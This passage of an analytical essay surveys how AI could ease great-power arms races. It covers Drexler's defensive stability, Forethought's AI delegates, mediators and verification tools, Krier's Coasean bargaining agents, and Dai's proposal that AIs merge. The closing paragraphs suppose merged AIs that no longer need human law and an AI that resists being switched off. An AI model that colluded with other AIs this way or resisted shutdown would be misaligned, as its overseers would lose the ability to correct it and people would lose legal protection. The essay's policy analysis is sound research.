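The same idea lowers the chance of success A needs to justify a grab in the resource example. If A subtracts half of B's gain from its own, then with a thousandfold expansion, grabbing becomes worthwhile at a 71% chance of success instead of 92%. If A subtracts all of B's gain, an even split is worth nothing to it, however large the total, and any chance of success justifies a grab.

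Much therefore depends on why states want to be stronger than their rivals. If they want it mainly for protection, they might stop caring about a rival's wealth once it could no longer hurt them. Drexler relies on this, and writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

### The payoff matrix

Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, describes the security problem as a choice between two strategies. A state can seek domination through offensive superiority. Or it can cooperate in seeking defensive stability, his term for a state of affairs in which each side can defend itself and none can profitably attack. He gives these stylised payoffs, with A's first:

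| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The entry "±100?" means that neither side knows whether rivalry will bring it victory or ruin. A victor gets only slightly more than a cooperator because, as in the resource model, a dominant share of vast wealth is worth little more than a fair share.

Drexler writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. They do not do so today because they think it is technically impossible. No state will accept subordination, so rivalry looks like the only realistic option. He calls this a failure of knowledge and imagination. Many people assume that superintelligent AI could do almost anything, yet take for granted that it could not protect two countries from each other.

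Believing in the cooperative option would not be enough, though. Suppose, for illustration, that victory is worth 100, mutual cooperation 95, mutual rivalry 0 and ruin −100. A does better by seeking domination whether B cooperates (100 rather than 95) or also seeks domination (0 rather than −100). A one-shot game is therefore still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and would be for any value of mutual rivalry between −100 and 95. "Confidence in each other" has to include some assurance against cheating. Drexler accepts this, and says the path to defensive security must include confidence-building measures.

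Drexler's numbers make cheating much easier to deter. Suppose B catches a cheating A in time with probability *q*, and both then return to rivalry at 0. A can expect 100(1 − *q*) from cheating and 95 from cooperating, so cooperating is better for A if *q* is above 5%. In the earlier example, where racing alone was worth 3, mutual restraint 2 and mutual racing 1, the chance of detection had to be above 50%. But B would be unwise to accept a 5% chance of detection, because it would be ruined if it had misjudged how much A wanted to win.

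Drexler concedes that A might badly want to win. He says the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects material welfare and may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or of "reclaiming sacred national soil". If recovering a territory raised the value of domination to 150, B would need a 37% chance of catching A. At 200, it would need about 53%. Drexler replies, half jokingly, that each side could enjoy thwarting its adversary's supposed plans for world domination. A state that wants a particular island would probably not settle for that, and growth cannot give the same island to both sides. This is a practical concern, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

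The temptation to cheat might also be weaker than Drexler's numbers imply. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. A small change turns Drexler's matrix into a stag hunt. Suppose a state that seeks domination risks losing control of its own AI, an outcome it values at −100. If the risk is above 2.5%, and cooperation carries no such risk, seeking domination against a cooperative rival is worth less than the 95 from cooperating. Drexler's argument does not depend on this risk, since he expects people to be able to steer very capable AI.

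### Why uncertainty counts against racing

Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that no state has good reason to be confident of winning. Experts disagree about what today's systems can do, and AI that speeds up AI research makes sudden leaps more likely. States also do not know what their rivals have built or stolen. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years. Even a clear technical lead might not decide a war, since new weapons have often surprised the armies that used them.

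Removing this uncertainty would also be dangerous, because a state convinced it was losing might see defeat as a threat to its existence and strike first. Drexler mentions nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere off an enemy's coast. Their electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the response would be similarly limited.

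With the payoffs in Drexler's illustrative matrix, a state would prefer open rivalry to a deal that both sides keep only if it put its chance of winning above 97.5%. Rivalry with a chance *p* of winning is worth 200*p* − 100, and the deal is worth 95. Both sides could believe that they had a 90% chance of winning and still prefer the deal. In Fearon's dispute over a fixed prize, much less overconfidence was enough to eliminate the bargaining range.

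However, uncertainty pushes rivals towards a deal only if both sides recognise that they are uncertain. Drexler himself warns that rivals read the same situation differently, so reasonable hedging by one looks like aggression to another. Each side is also unsure whether the other would keep its word.

A formal model gives him partial support. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, consider two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing set at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can arise, depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are:

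- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than defeat.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.
- Both race, even if they acknowledge that this will probably end in ruin.

Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence may therefore encourage restraint, which fits Drexler's argument. But states find it hardest to predict the winner when they are almost level, and mutual racing is most likely then because each can hope to win by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited at present, but expect them to improve as people take the danger more seriously.

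### Defensive stability

States that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race, because one side's means of protection may threaten the other. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that it is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A state can then protect itself without alarming others, and they can tell whether it is preparing to attack.

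In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) thinks AI can bring about both conditions. He expects AI to let countries design and build complex systems very quickly and in enormous numbers. Defenders could then succeed by greatly outnumbering the attacking missiles. Even if stopping one missile takes ten interceptors, a country with a hundred interceptors per missile is fairly safe. Countries would need verification to keep the number of missiles down and to show that the defensive systems could not be used for attack. For this he relies on structured transparency, which reveals the agreed facts while keeping other information secret.

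The general idea is old. In 1933 President Roosevelt told a disarmament conference in Geneva that if every nation gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defences would become impregnable. A similar agreement had already worked for a while in the Pacific. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which made it harder for either to attack the other at home. But such treaties have been rare. Jervis suggests that states are not always willing to guarantee each other's security, or that they cannot easily tell which weapons are defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

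This history counts against the simplest version of Drexler's diagnosis, that rivals do not see the cooperative option. The statesmen of the 1930s had considered defensive stability but could not agree on how to achieve it. Today's leaders may have missed that AI could remove the technical obstacles. But if agreement failed in the 1930s because some leaders wanted to expand, as Hitler did, better technology would have helped only by making expansion impossible.

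Defences can also help an attacker. Egypt relied on anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. The problem is worse with nuclear weapons, because fear of retaliation helps restrain each side. If one side completed a reliable shield first, it could attack without that fear. The transition to defensive stability might therefore be more dangerous than the arms race it replaced, unless both sides built their defences at the same pace. Drexler does call for coordinated deployment, in small stages that each reduce the risk.

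Drexler expects the necessary capabilities to arrive in sequence, starting with provably secure software and then structured transparency, which depends on trustworthy software. Much greater manufacturing capacity and the ability to deploy new kinds of system quickly would follow, with overwhelming defences last. It helps that verification would arrive before the new factories, but the factories would arrive before the defences and could also make offensive weapons. Drexler counts it as an advantage that states could turn technology developed for offence to defensive purposes. They could presumably also convert it back to offensive use, so inspectors would need to watch the factories as well as the weapons.

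Drexler answers people who doubt that such defences could work with what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." For instance, even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. The difficulty is in positioning the AI properly, because rivals would have to let the monitors in, and whoever controlled the monitors would have great power over everyone else. Drexler acknowledges that monitoring on this scale suggests a dystopia, but he thinks any realistic way of governing such power will have to involve AI.

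### Coercive cooperation

*Coercive Cooperation* names three obstacles that could remain even if defensive stability were feasible. One side may not understand that it is feasible, military institutions on both sides exist to win, and each side fears that the other will exploit any concession. The third is a problem of trust and commitment, so Drexler's explanation is not only that rivals fail to see the cooperative option.

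Drexler proposes that a state that understands the opportunity to cooperate should press its rival to accept it. He calls this coercive cooperation because the pressure is meant to produce an arrangement that benefits both sides, unlike ordinary coercion, which extracts a concession. The state would use diplomatic leverage and draw attention to the growing risks of the race. It could expect some officials on the other side to agree already, and would try to strengthen their position without a public confrontation. The rival would be welcome to apply the same pressure in return.

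Drexler borrows the distinction between threats and warnings from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), which applied game theory to deterrence. Someone making a threat says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes, while someone giving a warning describes what he would have good reason to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat. A warning can benefit both parties, because the listener understands the situation better and may avoid an outcome neither wants.

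"If we both keep racing, we both risk destruction" is a warning of this kind. The speaker need not threaten any punishment, so the listener doesn't have to judge whether the speaker would carry it out. Drexler expects states to use threats as well, despite their "potentially toxic side-effects".

Schelling adds that even a true warning can be hard to convey credibly. A state that hoped to trick its rival into slowing down would also talk about shared danger. Drexler proposes resting the case on facts the rival can check for itself, using openly published technical and strategic analysis produced by AI. This seems promising for claims about engineering, since scientists in both countries can find out whether a defensive system would work, but they cannot establish in the same way whether the country proposing it is sincere.

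Drexler adds that if a rival understands mutual security and still rejects it, this may be a sign of hostile intent, and a military build-up would be a natural response. His plan could go badly wrong here, because a state might refuse for other reasons. It might doubt that the defences would work, or think that the country with the better AI would get better defences. It would then see the build-up as proof that it had been right to refuse.

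### Preparing now and pivoting later

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* recommends that states prepare plans for cooperation while they compete, and "pivot" to those plans when the risks become intolerable. Drexler does not ask states to stop competing now, which he considers unrealistic.

In his scenario, analysts first study how AI could support defence and verification. Experts from rival countries discuss the results in unofficial "track-two" talks, which commit no government. As AI advances, growing uncertainty forces governments to reconsider, and the analysts' plans become the basis for official negotiations. Verified steps then build confidence, and both sides rapidly shift their forces towards defence. The great powers keep their autonomy and some of their quarrels, but the quarrels no longer threaten their existence. In the 2018 talk he predicted that "a hard shove from reality"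 would discredit the old policies, and that leaders would then look for whatever alternative was ready.

Apart from designing and building the defences, AI has four jobs in this plan:

- **Strategic analysis.** AI explores a very large number of options and assesses how different military forces would interact.
- **Deliberation.** AI helps interest groups and nations to recognise aims that they share.
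- **Negotiation.** AI helps the parties to understand possible deals whose details are too intricate for people to work out alone.
- **Confidence-building.** AI finds a sequence of steps that reduces risk, and helps to develop the verification systems.

For Drexler, the main bottleneck is that nobody considers some of the options, and AI help with analysis and deliberation addresses this. Help with intricate negotiations reduces transaction costs, and confidence-building addresses problems of trust. Several AI systems with different biases could check one another, so his proposal does not require any single system to be impartial. This would matter to governments that refused to rely on a rival's AI.

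The plan also gives powerful groups such as defence contractors and military laboratories a reason to support it. Arms control usually threatens their budgets, but Drexler's plan would give them more work than before, designing and building the new defences. He also argues that national leaders need not endorse the preparations in advance. Analysts can do the work while official policy stays the same, so little is lost if the chance to cooperate never comes.

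*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, calls this approach "strategic judo" because he wants to arrange matters so that the great powers pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. The guide also lists open questions, including which concrete actions would bring a Paretotopian world closer and what a realistic transition would look like.

Timing may be the hardest of these. Drexler wants the pivot to come late, but before a crisis. But late in an AI race the balance of power may be shifting quickly, and Fearon's account of commitment problems suggests that this is when a weakening state has most reason to attack. The leading state could offer a joint defence programme, but its rival would have to believe that the offer would still stand a year later, when the leader was much stronger. Working defences would reduce the need for such trust, but on Drexler's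 own timetable they arrive last. Until then the parties would depend on promises, and the main penalty for breaking one would be a return to the race, which a state already far ahead might not mind.

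## AI tools for existential security: too little bandwidth and too little trust

Drexler expects AI to help with negotiation and verification once leaders believe that cooperation is possible. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for Forethought by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, focuses more on parties who already believe it. Rivals who want the same agreement may still fail to reach it because they lack the time to work through the possible terms, a safe way to share secrets, and a reliable way to check on each other. In April 2026, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, with Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar, described tools for these problems in more detail in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. They call the tools "defense-favoured" because they hope to build versions that are more useful for protection than for harm.

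The 2025 paper divides helpful AI applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people recognize a danger and work out how to respond. Coordination tools help them agree on a response. Risk-targeted tools carry out part of that response, for instance by automating AI safety research or detecting a new virus early.

Epistemic and risk-targeted tools can also make agreements easier. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with good track records could bring the parties' expectations closer, which would help when rivals are each too confident of winning. Better computer security would also help, because a pause by the leading companies achieves little if someone can steal their best model and continue from there.

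### Three coordination tools

Automated negotiation would help where the people involved in talks lack the bandwidth to read, discuss and compare proposals. Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million packages, and five parties can form 26 coalitions of two or more. Human negotiators will look at only a few of these. Forethought imagines AI systems that search a large range of agreements and assess what each coalition would think of them. The systems could also consider facts that the parties keep from one another.

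Treaty verification tools address a lack of trust. They are meant to help when every decision-maker would be happy with an agreement if they could rely on the others to keep it. AI could improve monitoring systems, or act as an arms inspector that does not leak what it sees.

Such a tool is most useful in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, a company should slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, so monitoring that raised its confidence from 50% to 80% would change its decision. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, monitoring works only if cheating is also penalized. Forethought says that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions, but does not explain what those systems would do to a state that broke the provisions.

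Structured transparency can deal with threats from people who are not party to any agreement. If technology makes extremely destructive weapons easy to build, governments will want to watch many more people, who will object to the loss of privacy. An AI monitor could report only signs of weapon-building. An AI company could also use one to learn how customers use its models without letting employees read the conversations.

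### A delegate for each side and a mediator between them

The 2026 sketches use two kinds of AI system for automated negotiation. An AI delegate negotiates for one party, its principal. An AI mediator serves all the parties and proposes deals to them. They would work as follows:

1. Each delegate reads the relevant documents and questions its principal about the main uncertainties, to build up a model of what the principal wants.
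2. The delegate considers how the negotiation is likely to go and chooses a strategy. If something important comes up and it cannot confidently predict the principal's view, it asks.
3. The mediator talks to each side in confidence.
4. The mediator searches for deals that every party would think well of, and sends proposals to the delegates.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal to its principal, with an analysis of the trade-offs and of why better terms would be hard to get.

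Developers would train the delegate to get results that its principal values. They would train the mediator to find outcomes that are fair to everyone, while giving the parties as little reason as possible to mislead it. A trusted third party could run the mediator. When the stakes are higher, Forethought suggests publishing its code and protecting it with cryptography.

This mediator can only make suggestions, unlike the one in the *CoopEval* experiments. Each party can still reject a deal, or accept it and cheat.

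### An example: two companies discuss a delay

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to train a much larger model and are discussing a joint delay. Alder has asked for a four-month halt to all training, while Birch has offered to halt only runs above an agreed size, for two months. Neither will accept the other's terms.

Each company is hiding something from the other. Alder's engineers have found a fault in its latest model and need four months to fix it. A two-month delay would set Alder back without giving it enough time for the fix. Alder doesn't tell Birch about the fault because the news could reach Alder's customers, and because Birch would demand more in return for the extra two months. Birch has promised a bank a small specialised model by the autumn, and would break that contract if it stopped all training. It doesn't tell Alder because Alder might try to win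 the bank's business.

Each delegate learns its own company's secret from internal documents. Birch's delegate is unsure whether investors would tolerate a four-month delay, so it asks the chief executive, who thinks they would. The delegates then score the possible deals, with 0 meaning that a deal is no better or worse than having none:

| Deal | Alder's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two months, all training | −1 | −2 |
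| Two months, large runs only | −2 | 3 |
| Four months, all training | 5 | −4 |
| Four months, large runs only | 4 | 1 |

Only a four-month delay to large runs leaves both companies better off. Human negotiators could easily find it among four options, but each has a reason not to suggest it. If Alder offered to allow small runs, Birch might guess how badly Alder wanted the four months. The mediator can compare the two columns without showing either company the other's:

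| System | What it knows | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's delegate | The fault, the time needed to fix it, and Alder's scores | Alder's scores, to the mediator |
| Birch's delegate | The bank contract, the investors' patience, and Birch's scores | Birch's scores, to the mediator |
| Mediator | Both sets of scores, but not the reasons for them | The proposed deal, to both delegates |

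Alder's delegate reports that the proposal gives Alder's engineers the four months they need, and that a ban on all training is probably unachievable. Birch's delegate reports that the bank contract is safe, and that Alder probably wouldn't agree to a shorter delay.

Even if the mediator discloses nothing else, Birch now knows from the proposal that Alder might accept a deal that allows small runs. Birch can reject the proposal and use that knowledge later. The mediator could reduce this problem by asking each delegate privately about several deals and announcing one only if both accept it.

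Birch's delegate could also lie, for example by scoring the four-month deal at −1 instead of 1 to try to get the mediator to add a payment from Alder. Forethought accepts that misleading the mediator will sometimes benefit a party, unless the parties give up many good deals. It hopes to make such cases rare or hard to recognise.

The proposed deal is also harder to check than the one Alder first asked for. Any training run would violate a ban on all training, but to enforce a size limit, an inspector has to establish that a dozen small runs are not parts of one large run. A negotiation tool that finds more complex deals therefore creates more work for verification tools.

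### Meetings, disputes and introductions

Fast facilitation would help groups of 3 to 300 people make decisions. An AI system would interview each person briefly in private, work out where they agree and disagree, and identify whose input is most likely to change that assessment. It would then propose a statement or a next step and revise it in response to complaints. Companies drafting the common safety standards that Amodei wants could use such a system to find out what they already agree on.

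AI arbitration would make disputes cheaper to settle. Before the parties sign a contract, the system would flag unclear terms and confirm that its interpretation of the rest is correct. If a dispute arises later, it would gather documents, take arguments from each side, simulate a debate between reasonable points of view and explain its ruling. It could also release money the parties had deposited in advance. The loser could pay a small fee for a more thorough review by the system, or a larger fee to involve human auditors.

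According to the sketches, the risk of an expensive dispute now prevents many deals. Suppose a deal would leave each side 10 better off, but there is a 50% chance of a dispute that costs each side 25. The expected cost is 12.5, so neither side will sign. If AI arbitration reduces the cost of a dispute to 4, the expected cost falls to 2 and the deal is worth making. Companies could then ask a court to enforce the ruling, but governments usually have no such court, so cheaper arbitration would help less with treaties.

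Background networking would introduce people who could gain from dealing with each other. AI helpers would build a private profile of what each user wants, search a registry of other people's wants and offers, and reveal just enough to show whether a match is worth exploring. The great powers and the leading AI companies already know each other, but officials in rival countries who favour restraint may not. Introducing them could lead to the kind of unofficial talks that Drexler recommends, though an official in an authoritarian state might take a serious risk by joining.

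Forethought also proposes a form of structured transparency that would help citizens hold institutions to account. An AI system would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report discrepancies without publishing the records. According to the paper, such oversight might have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions in Britain that resulted from the Post Office's Horizon computer system. It could also show whether an AI company's public statements about safety match its own test results.

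"AI tools for existential security" uses the term "charter tech" for tools that analyse the rules of institutions. Given a draft treaty, the tool would model each member's power and incentives, predict how members would behave, look for ways to abuse the rules, and suggest safer wording. For example, it might detect that a voting rule lets a country block any inspection of itself. This is more modest than having AI design whole institutions, because charter tech mainly tests and repairs rules that people have written, and those people can judge each suggested change.

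### What is feasible now

The sketches list six main tools, roughly in order of how achievable the authors thought they were in April 2026. The last, confidential monitoring, relies on a confidential AI auditor, which examines one party's secret data, reports only the agreed findings and keeps nothing.

| Tool | What the authors thought AI could already do | What they thought was missing or difficult |
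|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Much of the task, since a 2024 system called the Habermas Machine did a version of it | Clear advantages over other methods, and protection against users who lie or try to manipulate the AI |
| Automated negotiation | Experiments and low-stakes bargaining | Security, and delegates that serve a principal's real interests instead of flattering them |
| Arbitration | Basic versions of reading contracts, gathering evidence and explaining a decision | Judgement in high-stakes cases, handling conflicting evidence about real events, and provable neutrality |
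| Background networking | Finding good matches | A way to protect users' privacy without helping criminals to collude |
| Democratic oversight | Checking records, with people reviewing the most serious findings | Very few false alarms, and resistance to doctored records |
| Confidential monitoring | Prototypes, and perhaps some early legal or financial audits | Very high reliability |

*AI tools for existential security* says of automated negotiation that "the kind of security needed for high-stakes applications isn't possible today". States and leading AI companies would need that security. A spy who broke into Alder and Birch's mediator could learn both companies' bargaining positions. If the companies feared this, they would withhold any information that would hurt them too much if it leaked, and the mediator would find fewer deals.

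Forethought recommends starting with small matters, such as office temperature, and building up to larger ones. This would probably show developers whether delegates represent people faithfully. It would reveal less about security, since intelligence agencies have no reason to attack a system that handles only minor matters. More capable models should help with judgement and conflicting evidence, and some of the April assessments may already be too pessimistic. But attackers can also use better models, and a government that distrusts the mediator's operator has no reason to change its mind because the mediator is more capable.

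### Related proposals

A year before the 2025 paper, Lukas Finnveden proposed work on AI-assisted negotiation in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). Finnveden was unsure what the bottlenecks were but suggested bandwidth as one possibility. AI systems are cheaper and faster than human negotiators, so they might find agreements that involve more parties and more options, and people could still approve the result.

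Finnveden suggests, more speculatively, that AI could make it safer to discuss an offer. If Alder's chief executive asks about a deal that allows small training runs, Birch will conclude that Alder might accept one. If Alder's AI delegate asks, Alder can say that the delegate made a mistake, so Alder gives away less bargaining power by exploring the idea. This advantage would shrink as delegates became more reliable, because Birch would stop believing the excuse.

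Another article in Forethought's *Project Ideas* deals more with trust. Finnveden suggests a rule that no country may start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, unless most other countries agree or somebody else has already started one. Another possible rule would limit technological and economic growth to five times its 2023 rate. Such rules would work much better if rivals such as the United States and China could monitor each other closely enough to rule out secret AI research. Finnveden also notes that a party could make a promise credible by programming an AI system to keep it and then handing over control, though the same method would work for threats.

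The list includes Drexler's diagnosis. Finnveden wants someone to make a convincing case that everyone could get what they want from advanced AI if they coordinated, because this would give people a reason to try. Together, the 2024 articles treat bandwidth as one possible obstacle among several.

The Future of Life Foundation includes coordination tools in a broader programme called AI for human reasoning. Its 2025 announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects that could help people coordinate or understand the world better. Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, discusses negotiation alongside collective fact-checking and scenario planning in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better with Oly Sourbut*. Combining tools for coordination with tools for understanding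 makes sense if parties often fail to agree because they misjudge their situation, as Fearon suspected some leaders do.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours endorsed negotiation, verification and structured transparency tools in September 2025. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes a hypothetical system that rapidly simulates thousands of hours of negotiation before making a proposal, and cites Fearon's explanation of war. 80,000 Hours is more cautious than Forethought, because nobody yet knows which projects will be useful and some could do harm. It would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on AI tools for better decisions, while Forethought thinks about 30% of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on speeding up helpful AI applications.

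The three organisations share people and ideas, so their support is weaker evidence than it might seem. Sourbut co-wrote Forethought's sketches, and 80,000 Hours says it drew extensively on the 2025 paper.

### Whether willing parties mainly lack bandwidth or trust

These proposals are most useful if the parties are willing to agree but lack bandwidth, a safe way to share secrets, or a way to check each other. Diplomats report a shortage of bandwidth. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) covers a discussion of MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center on using AI in negotiations. One panellist, Gabriela Ramos, described the work behind UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries.

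UNESCO's members still adopted that recommendation in 2021, so the workload made agreement harder but did not prevent it. The recommendation is not binding, which made it easier to accept. Stronger evidence that too little bandwidth prevents agreements would be a deal that all the parties wanted but abandoned because they could not work out the terms in time.

Agreements to slow AI development may depend more on trust than on bandwidth. A general pause, which Amodei considers the least feasible international deal, may well be the simplest to draft. It is hard to agree on because each side would give up a great deal and lose even more if the other cheated. A tool that searched a million packages of terms would not remove the fear of cheating, though it might find a smaller deal in which each side risked less.

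Forethought seems to share this emphasis. Its overview of the series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), separates tools that make talks faster and cheaper from tools for "assurance and privacy", which help people trust what they cannot see. In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, Forethought is particularly enthusiastic about the assurance and privacy tools. It expects automated negotiation to help most where there are too many possible compromises to search by hand, as in diplomacy over many issues at once.

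Neither kind of tool makes the parties want to agree. The 2026 sketches express the hope that better coordination would make AI developers "able to choose to be cautious", but this helps only if they would choose caution. 80,000 Hours thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, overlooking the consequences or failing to find a better solution, and that few people want to cause harm. But an executive who gains personally from racing fits none of these descriptions. If Birch's chief executive cared above all about being first, Birch's delegate would score every delay below zero, and the mediator would correctly report that it could find no deal.

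## Cheap bargaining or binding promises: two further diagnoses

Forethought's tools address both too little bandwidth and too little trust. Other writers focus mainly on one of these problems. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that people miss countless good deals because bargaining costs too much, and that AI agents could make it almost free. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Others think enforcing promises is the harder problem, and some suggest that rivals could jointly build an AI system to enforce them.

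### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase studied conflicts in which one party's activity harms another, such as a factory whose smoke reaches its neighbours. The Coase theorem holds that if everyone knows who has which rights, and the parties can bargain at no cost, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient if no further deal could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

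One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck that could take a short cut through a residential street. Suppose the short cut saves the delivery company $12. Forty households live on the street, and each would put up with the fumes for 20 cents, or $8 in total. If the residents have the right to keep trucks out, the company pays them between $8 and $12 and the truck drives through. If the company has the right to use the street, the residents would have to offer it at least $12 to stay away, which is more than clean air is worth to them, so the truck still drives through.

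Now suppose one household has a child with asthma and would want $9, which brings the harm from the fumes to $16.80. Who starts with the right affects who pays, but the truck goes round either way. If the residents hold the right, the company won't pay them $16.80 to drive through. If the company holds it, the residents can pay the company between $12 and $16.80 to go round.

In practice, forty households would never hold this negotiation. If it took a dollar's worth of each household's time, the talks would cost $40, and the households could gain at most $4.80. So the city council either bans trucks from both streets or allows them on both, and either rule is wrong for one of the streets.

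### A price for every street

Krier expects people to have personal AI agents that know their preferences in detail. A resident's agent would post a price for driving past the house, and the truck's agent would add up the prices and compare the total with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, the agents would drop their prices to clear the road. If negotiating cost a cent per household, the talks would cost 40 cents in total, and the deal would be worth making.

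A resident with a veto could still hold out for most of the gain. Krier's answer is a bargaining club, which he describes for homeowners dealing with a property developer. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says members would have no reason to exaggerate, because all of them receive the same price and an inflated entry might prevent a deal. But anyone who can guess roughly what the buyer will pay still has some reason to exaggerate. Suppose the truck company must pay every household the highest minimum that anyone entered, which is 25 cents. The household that entered it could have said 29 cents, and the company would still have paid, because 40 × $0.29 is $11.60.

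Krier also grants that who starts with which rights matters more than the theorem implies. A poor household might sell its right to clean air cheaply because it needs the money, and people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He thinks existing law and democratic politics should decide how rights are initially assigned.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. Agents would also make it cheaper to find out what people want and check who they are, which could make new kinds of market possible. But they also expect congestion and prices that are harder to understand, and they leave open whether people would be better off overall.

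A reader's comment under Krier's essay gives job applications as an example of congestion. AI has made customised applications trivial to send, so employers receive far more of them and find it harder to match people to jobs. Applying used to take effort, which showed that an applicant was serious. Fearon argued that diplomatic messages likewise fail to show seriousness when the sender loses nothing by sending them. If an AI delegate can draft a thousand treaty proposals overnight, a government that receives one learns very little about the sender's intentions.

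### What cheap bargaining leaves for states

Krier acknowledges that bargaining cannot stop someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because that person isn't seeking payment. Governments have to prohibit and prevent such acts. Bargaining agents also depend on courts to enforce their agreements, for example if the truck's agent agrees to a fee and the company refuses to pay.

Bargains are harder to enforce when the government is one of the parties. Suppose a ruler's grain monopoly earns him 60 a year and costs his subjects 150. By Coase's reasoning, they should pay him perhaps 100 a year to end it. But he can take the money and bring the monopoly back if he keeps his power, and his subjects have no reason to pay if he gives it up first. No outsider can enforce a contract with the ruler, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the problem of a "political Coase theorem". Krier proposes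 public records of what the agents have agreed, which would make a broken promise obvious, and automated auditing of the government. These help in countries where voters or judges can punish the ruler for what the records show.

Every government is in the ruler's position when it deals with another government. Krier suggests that agents might start with office thermostats and parking disputes, and perhaps one day help with disputes between states. But success with parking disputes would not show that agents could work without courts, because those disputes take place in countries that have courts.

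The savings would also be small relative to the value of the most important agreements. Cheap bargaining helps most when many people could each gain a little, but a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development has two main parties with enormous stakes. If the deal were worth $1 trillion to each side, a $100 million negotiation would use up 0.01% of that. Krier's diagnosis better fits AI companies within one country, since they can sign contracts that a court will enforce. It may also fit the minor clauses of a treaty with dozens of members.

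Without a court, the parties to a treaty have to enforce it themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes its draft treaty against superintelligence in *Summary* (2026). States could respond to a violation with sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those failed, with narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. The weak point is that states might not be willing to attack a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. In Schelling's terms, the prospect of such an attack is a threat, because the attackers would rather not carry it out when the time came.

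### Trading or merging

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that AI systems could avoid the enforcement problem by merging. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates more trouble from managers and staff who pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both of them.

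The simplest joint AI would maximise a weighted average of the two sets of aims, *w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>, where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> score outcomes for A and B. Nobody has to enforce a deal after a merger, because only one party is left, but A and B still have to bargain over *w*. Given the four deals that Alder and Birch were considering, the joint AI chooses the compromise, a four-month halt to large training runs, if Alder's weight is between 1/4 and 5/6. Above 5/6, it chooses a four-month halt to all training, which Birch considers much worse than no deal.

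If AIs could merge like this, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on them to maintain a legal system that also happened to protect human property. Merging might also conflict with safety, because an AI that lets its owners switch it off or change its aims would make a poor partner for one that does not. Careful developers might therefore be at a disadvantage.

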